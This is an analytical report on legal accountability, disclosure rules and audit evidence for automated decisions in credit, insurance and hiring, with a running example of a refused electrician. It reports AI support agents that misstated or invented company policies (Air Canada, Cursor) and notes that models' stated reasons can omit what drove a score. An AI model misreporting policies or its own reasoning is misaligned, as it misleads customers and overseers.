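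Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. Registration would give a regulator a list of tools to inspect, though the regulator would still have to look for firms that failed to register. A lender that rents a language model would need to identify the model version, prompt and threshold in each entry, and update the entry whenever any of these changed.

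## Cases brought by affected people and regulators

New York's regulator relied on complaints about hiring tools, but most test calls to its helpline never reached the regulator. Elsewhere, customers, drivers and job applicants have taken their complaints to tribunals, courts and data protection authorities. Most of these cases concern older software that scores or sorts people, but a firm that uses a language model to make decisions will have to meet the same legal tests.

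### Support systems that misstated a policy

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied well within the 90 days, but the airline refused the claim.

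In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. An Air Canada employee had already admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words". The tribunal called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

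Moffatt's screenshot was the decisive evidence. Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision mentions no tests of the chatbot's answers. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

The ruling leaves firms a possible defence. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A firm that had tested its support model thoroughly could argue that it had taken reasonable care and that nobody could have foreseen one strange answer.

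The tribunal also seems to have made two addition errors of $10 each, and so awarded Moffatt $20 too little. Anyone can find the errors because the decision lists every fare, charge and tax, whereas the electrician's refusal letter gives her no calculation to check.

A clearer example of a language model inventing a policy came in April 2025, from the company behind Cursor, a programming tool. Some users were logged out when they switched between computers. The company's AI support agent, which signed its emails "Sam", told them that a subscription covered only one device, although the company had no such rule. Users compared the replies on Reddit, and some cancelled their subscriptions before a co-founder apologised. He said the company would label AI replies to support emails from then on.

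Customers could expose both mistakes by comparing the answers with the firms' actual policies. A loan applicant can't check a score this way. If a model scores the electrician at 57, no document states what her score should have been.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It was the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers they flagged for possible fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips without intending to complete them. The authority also found that software had suspended drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. Nothing in the regulators' summaries suggests that Uber used a language model.

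The authority found that Uber had committed two violations by making fully automated decisions that seriously affected drivers, who lost their income from the platform while suspended, and by not telling them enough about those decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French data protection regulator, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud.

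Uber could answer the charge better with records of who looked at each driver's case, what they saw and how often they reversed the software, because a policy of human review doesn't prove that anyone reviewed a particular case. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the authority held that human review counts only if it is effective and can change the outcome. A lender whose officers confirm every refusal within seconds would struggle to pass that test, even if it could name the officer in each case.

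The Uber case began with a complaint from French drivers, who numbered 171 according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, took the complaint to CNIL, the French data protection authority, in 2020. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, had helped drivers request data about Uber's automated decisions.

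The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practices, according to the European Data Protection Board. The Dutch authority had already fined the company €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the European Union. Uber has appealed the latest fine, and no court has given a final decision.

The fine is a poor measure of the harm because the authority calculated it as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025. None of the money compensates drivers, and PersonalData.io is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for them.

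### A lender that allegedly did not test for bias

The case most like the electrician's involved Earnest, an online student lender that agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. Earnest used automated scoring and fixed rules rather than a language model. The state's attorney general alleged that the scoring put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by taking into account the average default rate at the college an applicant had attended. One of the fixed rules automatically refused applicants who didn't have at least a green card, the permit for permanent residence.

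Suppose two graduates have the same income, debts and payment history. One attended a college where 12% of borrowers default, and the other attended a college where 3% do. A lender that uses the college's default rate treats the first graduate as riskier because of other students' defaults. If black students are overrepresented at colleges with high default rates, black applicants will score lower on average, even though the formula does not include race.

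The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. The settlement requires Earnest to adopt written policies on its use of AI, test for unfair lending and report to the attorney general. Because Earnest settled, no court examined the allegations, and the settlement doesn't establish how many people Earnest would have approved under a fairer system.

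Earnest could have found and removed the college default rate by reading its list of inputs. A lender that uses a language model has no such list, so it would have to change the college in copies of real files and compare the scores.

### Health insurance refused by prediction or in bulk

In November 2023 the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. nH Predict is a statistical prediction tool rather than a language model. It compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long the person will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying for care when the predicted time ran out, against the advice of the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only helps staff and families plan care and doesn't decide coverage.

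The complaint alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, because patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. These appeals don't give the error rate among the other 9,980 refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals would give a far better estimate.

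The dispute with another insurer, Cigna, is about human review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had compared the diagnosis with the treatment and grouped the mismatches for a doctor to sign. Cigna said the software was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI and helped pay doctors faster.

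Cigna's customers sued as well. In early 2025, federal judges dismissed parts of both lawsuits and let other parts continue. Neither judge decided whether the insurer in the case had wrongly refused anyone coverage.

If the reported time is right, Cigna's doctors could not have read the patients' files. Timing records can therefore show that a review was inadequate without anyone examining the software. A longer review isn't necessarily adequate, though, since participants in the experiments on reviewers often followed bad advice even when they had minutes to consider it.

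### Job applicants against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He sued the company in federal court in San Francisco in 2023, and three more applicants have joined as named plaintiffs. They allege that Workday's tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* calls the case the first to challenge AI screening software broadly.

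Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features at issue in the lawsuit. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. It is unclear whether any of them uses a language model. Workday says that the claims are false, that its tools consider only job qualifications and make no hiring decisions, and that it tests them rigorously.

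No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective action, in which each person must opt in. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard for this step is lenient. More than 15,000 people have since joined. In June 2026 she let most of the newer claims proceed, including one that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

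To show disparate impact, the plaintiffs need evidence of how the tools scored applicants and which groups those applicants belonged to, but they have had trouble getting either.

In the Northern District of California case *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), the plaintiffs first asked for the group membership of the people in Workday's bias-testing data. The court accepted the company's statement that no group membership data existed. Workday must have tested some other way, perhaps by estimating which group each person belonged to, but the plaintiffs couldn't check how well that worked.

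*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that in May 2026 the court also refused to make Workday hand over the bias-testing data. The court ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the tests were used to provide legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. Workday had published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, but the court held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege.

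A firm can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and still withhold the test data from people who sue it for bias. The ruling may also discourage firms from voluntarily sharing such data with a regulator, since withholding it helped Workday. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend having lawyers direct the tests. This can make candid testing easier, because a firm is more willing to look for problems if the results won't become evidence against it. But applicants have no reason to be reassured by a test that nobody outside the firm may see.

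The third request was for the records of people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers. The court refused that too, because the customers own the records. CDF Labor Law (2026) traces this ownership to Workday's standard contract. Yet when the plaintiffs approached employers, some told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to cooperate. The plaintiffs did obtain the reports that Workday files with the government about its own workforce, which are relevant because Workday hires with the same tools.

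Workday now relies partly on these gaps. On 10 November 2026 it asked Judge Lin not to let the plaintiffs represent a class that could include millions of applicants, and to break up the age collective. It argues that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. It says the expert also did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it, and that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in the collective. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

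One of its arguments is weaker than it sounds. The plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them. If employers with the feature rejected 95% of older applicants and those without it rejected 85%, a group of only rejected applicants would still report 100% rejection at both. A fair comparison would include everyone who applied, even those who got an interview.

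### How the faults came to light

Most of these disputes began when someone outside the firm noticed a problem. Moffatt kept a screenshot, Cursor's users compared emails, Uber's drivers asked for their data, and journalists obtained Cigna's figures. A state investigation found the fault in the Earnest case. None of the disputes is known to have started with a routine audit.

In each of these cases, the firm had not corrected the fault, or had not corrected it enough to prevent a dispute, before an outsider objected. This doesn't prove that complaints work better than audits. When an audit finds a fault and the firm corrects it, there may be nothing left to sue about, so successful audits rarely appear in court records.

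People are also more likely to complain about errors they can see in their own case. Moffatt could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy. An applicant whose chance of a loan fell from 55% to 47% because of her group can't see the difference, since she receives only one decision. CNA reports that experts think there are few lawsuits over hiring tools partly because many applicants don't know that employers use AI. Many borrowers and policyholders must also be unaware that lenders and insurers use it.

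The result of a case may depend on matters unrelated to the software. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in January 2026 a judge said evidence indicated that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two other recent hiring cases that employers won without the court deciding whether they had used AI. It would be a mistake for a regulator to treat those wins as evidence of sound software, or Earnest's settlement as proof of every allegation.

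The cases are more useful to an auditor as a list of records to demand than as a measure of how often systems fail. The missing evidence was usually ordinary records of what tests the firm had run, whether a person had looked at the file, and which applicants the software had scored. Uber and Workday might each have a good defence, but they would need such records to prove it.

### Whether the provider or the deployer answers

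In Moffatt's case, the tribunal only had to decide whether the airline was responsible for its own website, and it did not ask who had built the chatbot. Uber used its own system, and UnitedHealth owned the company that supplied nH Predict. In the Workday case, the provider is separate from the companies using its system, and the plaintiffs have sued the provider.

In 2024, Judge Lin let the case against Workday continue on the theory that Workday was an agent of its customers, but rejected the theory that it was an employment agency. The law covers both. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday recruits candidates for employers, so it did not count as an employment agency. The judge found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting some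 candidates and advancing others. The plaintiffs still have to prove that they did.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says that each customer turns on and configures the features and that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role separately for every job. The plaintiffs reply that Workday supplied the same screening system to all its customers. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, their main argument is that a single answer about the tools' effects would apply to everyone the tools screened.

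With a language model, either side could be right, because a gap between groups can come from the model itself or from one lender's prompt. An auditor could test this by running the same set of matched applications through the model with several lenders' prompts. If the gap appears with every prompt, it probably comes from the model, and the provider should explain it. If it appears with only one, that lender's prompt is the more likely cause, although the provider may have known that its model was sensitive to details in a prompt. No single lender can run this comparison, because it sees only its own prompt.

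The cases suggest who would be responsible for different faults at the electrician's bank or lender, but a court hearing her case would not have to follow any of them.

| Fault | Nearest case | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|---|
| The support model promises a refund of fees that the lender doesn't offer | Moffatt | The lender |
| The model closes her account and no one reviews it | Uber, in the European Union | The bank that closed it |
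| The lender's own rule penalises applicants from certain colleges | Earnest | The lender |
| A rented model scores her group lower whatever the prompt | Mobley | The lender, and possibly the provider if it counts as the lender's agent |

The last fault may be one that neither firm predicted. How much that matters depends on the legal claim. In a negligence case like Moffatt's, the lender could argue that a reasonable firm would not have found the fault, and its test records would be its best evidence. That argument would not defeat a disparate impact claim, where the law allows one, because a lender can be liable for a difference between groups even if nobody can explain it. The lender would still have to justify using the model that produced the difference.

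## What firms must tell people about an automated decision

The electrician can't check her score, so she depends on what the lender tells her. The lender could owe her four things: a statement that software took part in the decision, the reasons for this refusal, a review by a person, and an account of what the system does badly or what nobody understands about it. The law in Europe and the United States covers the first three unevenly and hardly addresses the fourth.

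### Data protection law in the European Union

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A firm may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

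Articles 13 and 14 require the firm to tell people in advance that it makes such decisions, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Under Article 15 a person can ask for the same information later, and the firm normally has a month to reply.

These duties apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender can try to avoid them by saying that an officer made the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA could argue that it made no lending decisions, because it only calculated scores and banks decided whom to lend to. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court treated the score itself as an automated decision where another firm "draws strongly" on it to enter or refuse a contract.

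The electrician's lender calculates its own score, so the ruling doesn't fit her case exactly. But an officer who confirms almost every recommendation is drawing strongly on the score, and a German court would probably apply the same reasoning. The lender's best defence would be records showing that officers read the files and often departed from the recommendation.

A second judgment, in February 2025, settled what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025). The court held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The central requirement, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, is to explain "the procedure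 and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU did not require the credit agency to hand over its algorithm, and said that a complex formula alone would not be an adequate explanation. It suggested that a firm might instead tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This at least lets someone outside the firm check the explanation, which the customer has no means of doing.

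The United Kingdom has loosened its version of these rules. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a firm can make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most legal grounds, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The firm must still tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

### European credit rules since November 2026

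A new consumer credit directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers lenders even when a person makes the final decision. Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* explains that the new rights arise whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The assessment doesn't have to be fully automated, so a lender can't avoid the duty by adding an officer to confirm the result.

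The applicant may ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, express her view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about these rights. If it rejects her application, it must tell her so without delay and disclose that the assessment used automated processing.

The directive protects people who borrow for private purposes, generally up to €100,000. If the electrician wanted the money for her business, she would have to rely on the GDPR, which protects her as an individual whatever the loan is for. An insurance customer or someone seeking a refund would also have to rely on the GDPR, and a refund may be too small for the decision to count as significant under Article 22.

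### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes software for assessing people's creditworthiness, for hiring, and for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The list does not include software for handling refunds, motor insurance claims or the closure of ordinary bank accounts.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. National Law Review reports that the start date for systems of this kind, including those for credit assessment, is now 2 December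 2027.

Article 86 gives a person who suffers an adverse decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Its start date could be disputed. The article is in a different chapter from the deployer's duties, so an applicant could claim that it took effect in August 2026 as originally planned. A lender could answer that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying systems don't apply until December 2027. The uncertainty matters less to borrowers, who are already entitled to an explanation under the credit directive, than to job applicants, who have no equivalent directive.

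### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law focuses on the reasons for a decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards.

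Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must describe factors it actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant might not see how that reason relates to repaying a loan. If a person judges the application, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed.

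In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, issued a circular applying these rules to complex algorithms. The agency told lenders they could not excuse vague reasons by saying their model was too complicated to explain. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned them against ticking the closest reason on the CFPB's sample form when the real reason was something else.

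The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) includes the second among the 67 documents that the agency withdrew together. The agency said the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" (quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*), but for now it does not rely on either document.

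The regulation and its commentary still require specific and accurate reasons after the withdrawal, because a circular only interprets the law. Applicants can also sue under the Act themselves. But the withdrawal removed a federal warning that the rule applies to models nobody can fully explain, and it reduced lenders' fear that the CFPB would enforce the rule.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

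The CFPB has gone further on discrimination by changing Regulation B itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule in force since 21 July 2026 removes the "effects test", also called disparate impact. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It does not change the duty to give reasons.

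According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. A language model seldom leaves such evidence. If it approves 55% of one group and 47% of another, there may be no document or email showing that anyone chose that result.

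Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. But no federal rule ever required a lender to tell rejected applicants how its decisions differed between groups, so applicants relied on regulators to look for those differences. Now that the CFPB has stopped looking, applicants are less likely to learn about them.

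### The Comptroller's framework and its critics

The framework that the OCC issued on 4 November 2026 and announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026) mentions reasons for refusal in a sample method for sorting a bank's AI uses into four tiers of risk. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that one factor in the method is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice. Real-time credit decisions are an example of the top tier, and underwriting in which AI assists a person falls into the second.

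According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC also says that meaningful human review requires a reviewer with the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change what the system does, and that clicking a button may not be enough. The agency suggests that banks consider whether their contracts require suppliers to give advance notice of material changes to a model. If a system goes wrong, the bank may need to identify everyone affected and assess the harm to each person.

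These are suggestions to examiners. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Departing from it is not in itself grounds for formal supervisory criticism. The framework does not cover online lenders that are not national banks.

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework in November 2026. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), it complained that the OCC had not dealt with the risk of models refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason, and had left banks to work out what AI means for fair lending. The group also wanted the OCC to state that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for AI risks.

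The first complaint is slightly overstated, since the framework does consider traceable reasons when rating risk. But a low score for explainability only leads to closer scrutiny and doesn't prevent a bank from using the model.

A Better Markets report called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. Audits would probably help borrowers more, because Regulation B already entitles applicants to reasons, but they have no assurance that anyone has compared those reasons with how the model behaves.

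### State laws

Several US states go beyond federal law by requiring notice or human review, but these laws help borrowers less than their subject matter suggests.

California's privacy regulator has written rules for software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including those on lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. From 1 January 2027, firms must give notice before they use such software, explain its logic and the outcome on request, and in many cases let people opt out. A firm need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with the authority to change the decision. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. However, California's privacy law exempts data already covered by federal financial privacy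 law, including most of the data in an ordinary consumer loan file.

From 1 July 2026, Connecticut's amended privacy law lets residents opt out of profiling used in significant automated decisions, even if a person is also involved. Where feasible, residents can also question a result, learn the reason for it and review the data behind it. The law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law. Since 1 January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in hiring and certain other employment decisions, but that law doesn't protect customers.

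Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the most ambitious of these laws. It required deployers to give notice, reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a person. It also required developers to tell deployers about their systems' known or foreseeable limitations. Lawmakers postponed the Act from February to the end of June 2026, then turned to a narrower replacement, due to start in January 2027, that focuses on notice, reasons and human review. The 2024 text is therefore not a reliable account of what a Colorado lender must do.

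### Conditions that the model's provider sets

A lender that rents a model also accepts the provider's terms, which can be stricter than the law. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 treats loan approvals, insurance claims and hiring as high-risk uses. For these uses, a qualified professional must review a decision that directly affects a consumer before it becomes final. If the firm presents the model's output directly to consumers, it must tell them that it used AI.

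OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as credit, insurance, housing and employment without human review. Its terms for individual users are stricter and forbid using output about a person to make credit, employment or insurance decisions about that person. A loan officer would break these terms by pasting an applicant's file into a personal ChatGPT account and using the output to decide on the loan.

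For a US borrower, these terms may be the only rules that require a person to look at her file. But she isn't a party to the contract, may not know which provider's model the lender uses, and can't enforce the terms. Anthropic's disclosure condition seems to depend on who writes the letter. If the model drafts it, the lender is presenting the model's output to a consumer, but if an officer reads the output and writes the letter, the lender could argue that it has nothing to disclose.

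### What the electrician receives in Germany and the United States

Suppose the electrician applies for a personal loan in December 2026, scores 57 against a threshold of 60, and is turned down after an officer confirms the recommendation.

In Germany, the lender must promptly tell her that it has refused the loan, that it processed her data automatically, and that she can ask for an explanation and a review by a person. The first letter need not give detailed reasons. If she asks, the lender has to explain which of her data it used and how they affected the assessment. She can then point out that the supposed debt was a transfer between her own accounts, and the lender must reconsider the decision.

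In the United States, her first letter will probably give more detail about the reasons for the refusal and less about everything else. It might list "insufficient length of credit history" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied the report and explain how she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. Federal law doesn't require the lender to mention the language model or to have a person reconsider the refusal.

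The German process depends on her asking, and many people won't ask. The US letter reaches every refused applicant who gets a statement of reasons, but "excessive obligations" may not alert her to the misread transfer. The most useful letter would combine the two by giving specific reasons at the start and a simple way to have someone correct the facts.

### Why the model's own reasons may not be the actual reasons

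The reasons that the model produced with its score are generated text, not a record of how it arrived at 57, and experiments have shown that such text can omit what changed the answer. Copying those reasons is the easiest way to write either explanation, but the letter could be inaccurate even if the lender acted in good faith. The lender would risk breaking the US rule against leaving out a principal reason and the European requirement to explain what it actually did with her data.

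Having the officer sign the letter doesn't solve the problem. If the officer made the decision, the letter must give the officer's own reasons, and an officer who confirmed the refusal within seconds may not have had any.

The lender could test its reasons in the way the CJEU's suggestion implies, by changing the data and measuring the result. Suppose it runs her file 20 times as it stands and 20 times with a longer credit history, and the average scores are 58 and 64. If the scores vary between runs as much as GPT-6 Luna's did in the tests by Ul Haq and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, the standard error of the difference is

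4.1 × √(2/20) ≈ 1.3 points.

The six-point difference is more than four times as large, so the lender has good evidence that her short history lowered her score. The lender still couldn't promise that a longer history would get her the loan, because about one run in six would fall below 60 even with an average of 64.

Her unchanged file averages 58 but would score 60 or more in about 31% of runs. Her short credit history lowered her score, but chance also affected whether she was refused that day. No standard list of reasons for refusal includes random variation in the lender's software, and a letter that cites only her credit history would leave out part of the explanation.

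A lender could avoid much of the difficulty by using the model only to extract facts from the documents, such as monthly income and existing debts, and using a fixed scorecard to make the decision. The lender could then take the principal reasons from the scorecard and list the extracted facts in the letter, where the electrician could spot the false debt. The lender would lose whatever else the model can infer from the file, but for a $4,000 loan that seems acceptable in exchange for reasons it can prove.

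### The system's limits

The four duties look like this for a lender, leaving aside state law and providers' terms.

| Rule | That software took part | Reasons for this decision | Human review | The system's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if solely automated | On request, if solely automated | Yes, in most such cases | No explicit duty |
| EU consumer credit directive | Yes | On request | Yes | Possibly |
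| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 | Main elements, on request; start date arguable | Oversight within the firm, but no right to a new decision | Owed to the deployer |
| US Regulation B | No | Yes, at once or on request | No | No |

The credit directive comes closest to imposing the fourth duty. Article 18(8), which Lawplayer reproduces, requires an explanation of the "logic and risks" of the automated processing. A court could read "risks" to include the chance that the model misreads a bank statement or scores the same file differently on another day, or more narrowly as the applicant's risk of being refused. A cautious lender would mention known sources of error.

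The AI Act deals with limits more directly. Providers of general-purpose models must already give the firms that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. Providers of high-risk systems will have to give deployers instructions covering accuracy and foreseeable risks. The lender that refuses the electrician may therefore hold a document describing the model's weaknesses but have no explicit duty to share any of it with her.

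Firms in both places can face penalties under consumer protection law for misleading claims, so a lender that advertised its model as free of bias would need evidence. A lender usually takes less legal risk by saying nothing about its model's reliability than by trying to describe it and getting something wrong.

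## Studies of how people understand a model's stated limits

Providers often publish a system card when they release a model. This document reports tests of the model and the weaknesses they revealed. The electrician's lender can read the card, but the electrician has to rely on the lender to tell her about the model's weaknesses.

### How a known limit gets lost

Suppose the provider of the lender's model writes in its 2026 system card that the model's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy on difficult questions. Real models often have this weakness. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the commercially available models it tested were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

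The provider measured this on its own test questions, so it doesn't know how often the model is wrong about the lender's files. Its warning is too general for the lender to act on without checking some of those files. The lender could have staff review 300 on which the model claimed at least 90% confidence. If they found mistakes in 45, the model would have been right on only 85% of the 300, and the lender could change its rules for sending files to an officer.

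The loan officer needs that figure because she decides how carefully to read each file. Her screen might show the score, the model's reasons and "94% confident", with no reminder that such confidence levels tend to be too high. If anyone at the lender read the system card, it may have been someone in purchasing or compliance who never speaks to her.

The electrician then gets a letter with two reasons for refusal. Everyone involved may have met their legal duties, but she doesn't learn that the model is less reliable on complicated files, and hers may well be one. If the lender added that "AI can make mistakes", she still wouldn't learn anything about this model, because that is true of every model.

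### What surveys show about public concern

Surveys suggest that people want to know more than this. For Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), the research organisation NORC questioned 4,073 US adults from a panel of randomly selected households. The survey ran in September and October 2025 and has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

NORC asked how concerned people were that AI in financial services "could result in unfair or biased treatment of groups". About 75% were at least somewhat concerned, including 31% who were very concerned. But when the same people chose up to three biggest risks from a list, only 16% chose increased bias. More chose errors (45%), job losses (41%) and decisions that are hard to understand or challenge (28%). Asked whether AI would increase or reduce discrimination by financial companies, 39% were unsure,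 26% expected an increase and 18% expected a reduction.

People can easily express concern about a harm that the question has just named. Their answers don't show that they have experienced bias, know how the systems work or would challenge a decision. Only tests of the systems can provide evidence that the systems are biased.

When asked whether current laws and regulations adequately protect them from the risks of AI in financial services, 8% of respondents said yes, 57% said no and 35% were unsure. In its earlier review of AI in consumer finance, Consumer Reports cited the 8% alongside the 75% without mentioning the people who were unsure. The question didn't test whether people knew what the law requires.

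The Consumer Reports survey covered seven kinds of encounter with AI in financial services, and at most 42% of people felt negative about each. Among those who reported an automated credit decision, 37% felt positive and 34% felt negative. These figures contradict Consumer Reports' summary of the survey, which says that most people who knew they had encountered AI in financial services had negative experiences.

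In the question most relevant to the electrician, people imagined that a lender had used AI to refuse them a loan and chose what they would want the lender to tell them.

| Information | If AI made the decision | If people made it without AI |
|---|---|---|
| All factors and how much each mattered | 63% | 61% |
| A specific reason, such as "three late payments" | 49% | 50% |
| What to do differently next time | 48% | 50% |
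| Why each factor is a risk | 43% | 39% |
| The specific data or rules used | 42% | 39% |
| A basic reason, such as too much debt | 35% | 37% |
| Only the decision | 5% | 6% |

People wanted much the same explanation whoever made the decision. The survey's options did not include the system's error rate or what nobody understands about the system, so the results can't show whether people want to know those things.

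In an online survey of 5,026 British people with bank accounts, 20% trusted AI tools such as ChatGPT to admit when they don't know something, and 56% did not. The research company Yonder ran the survey in April 2026 for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. Bias ranked last among 12 concerns about AI in financial services, with 42% highly concerned about it. The 42% doesn't show that the British worry less about bias than Americans, because it includes only people who chose one of the top three points on a seven-point scale.

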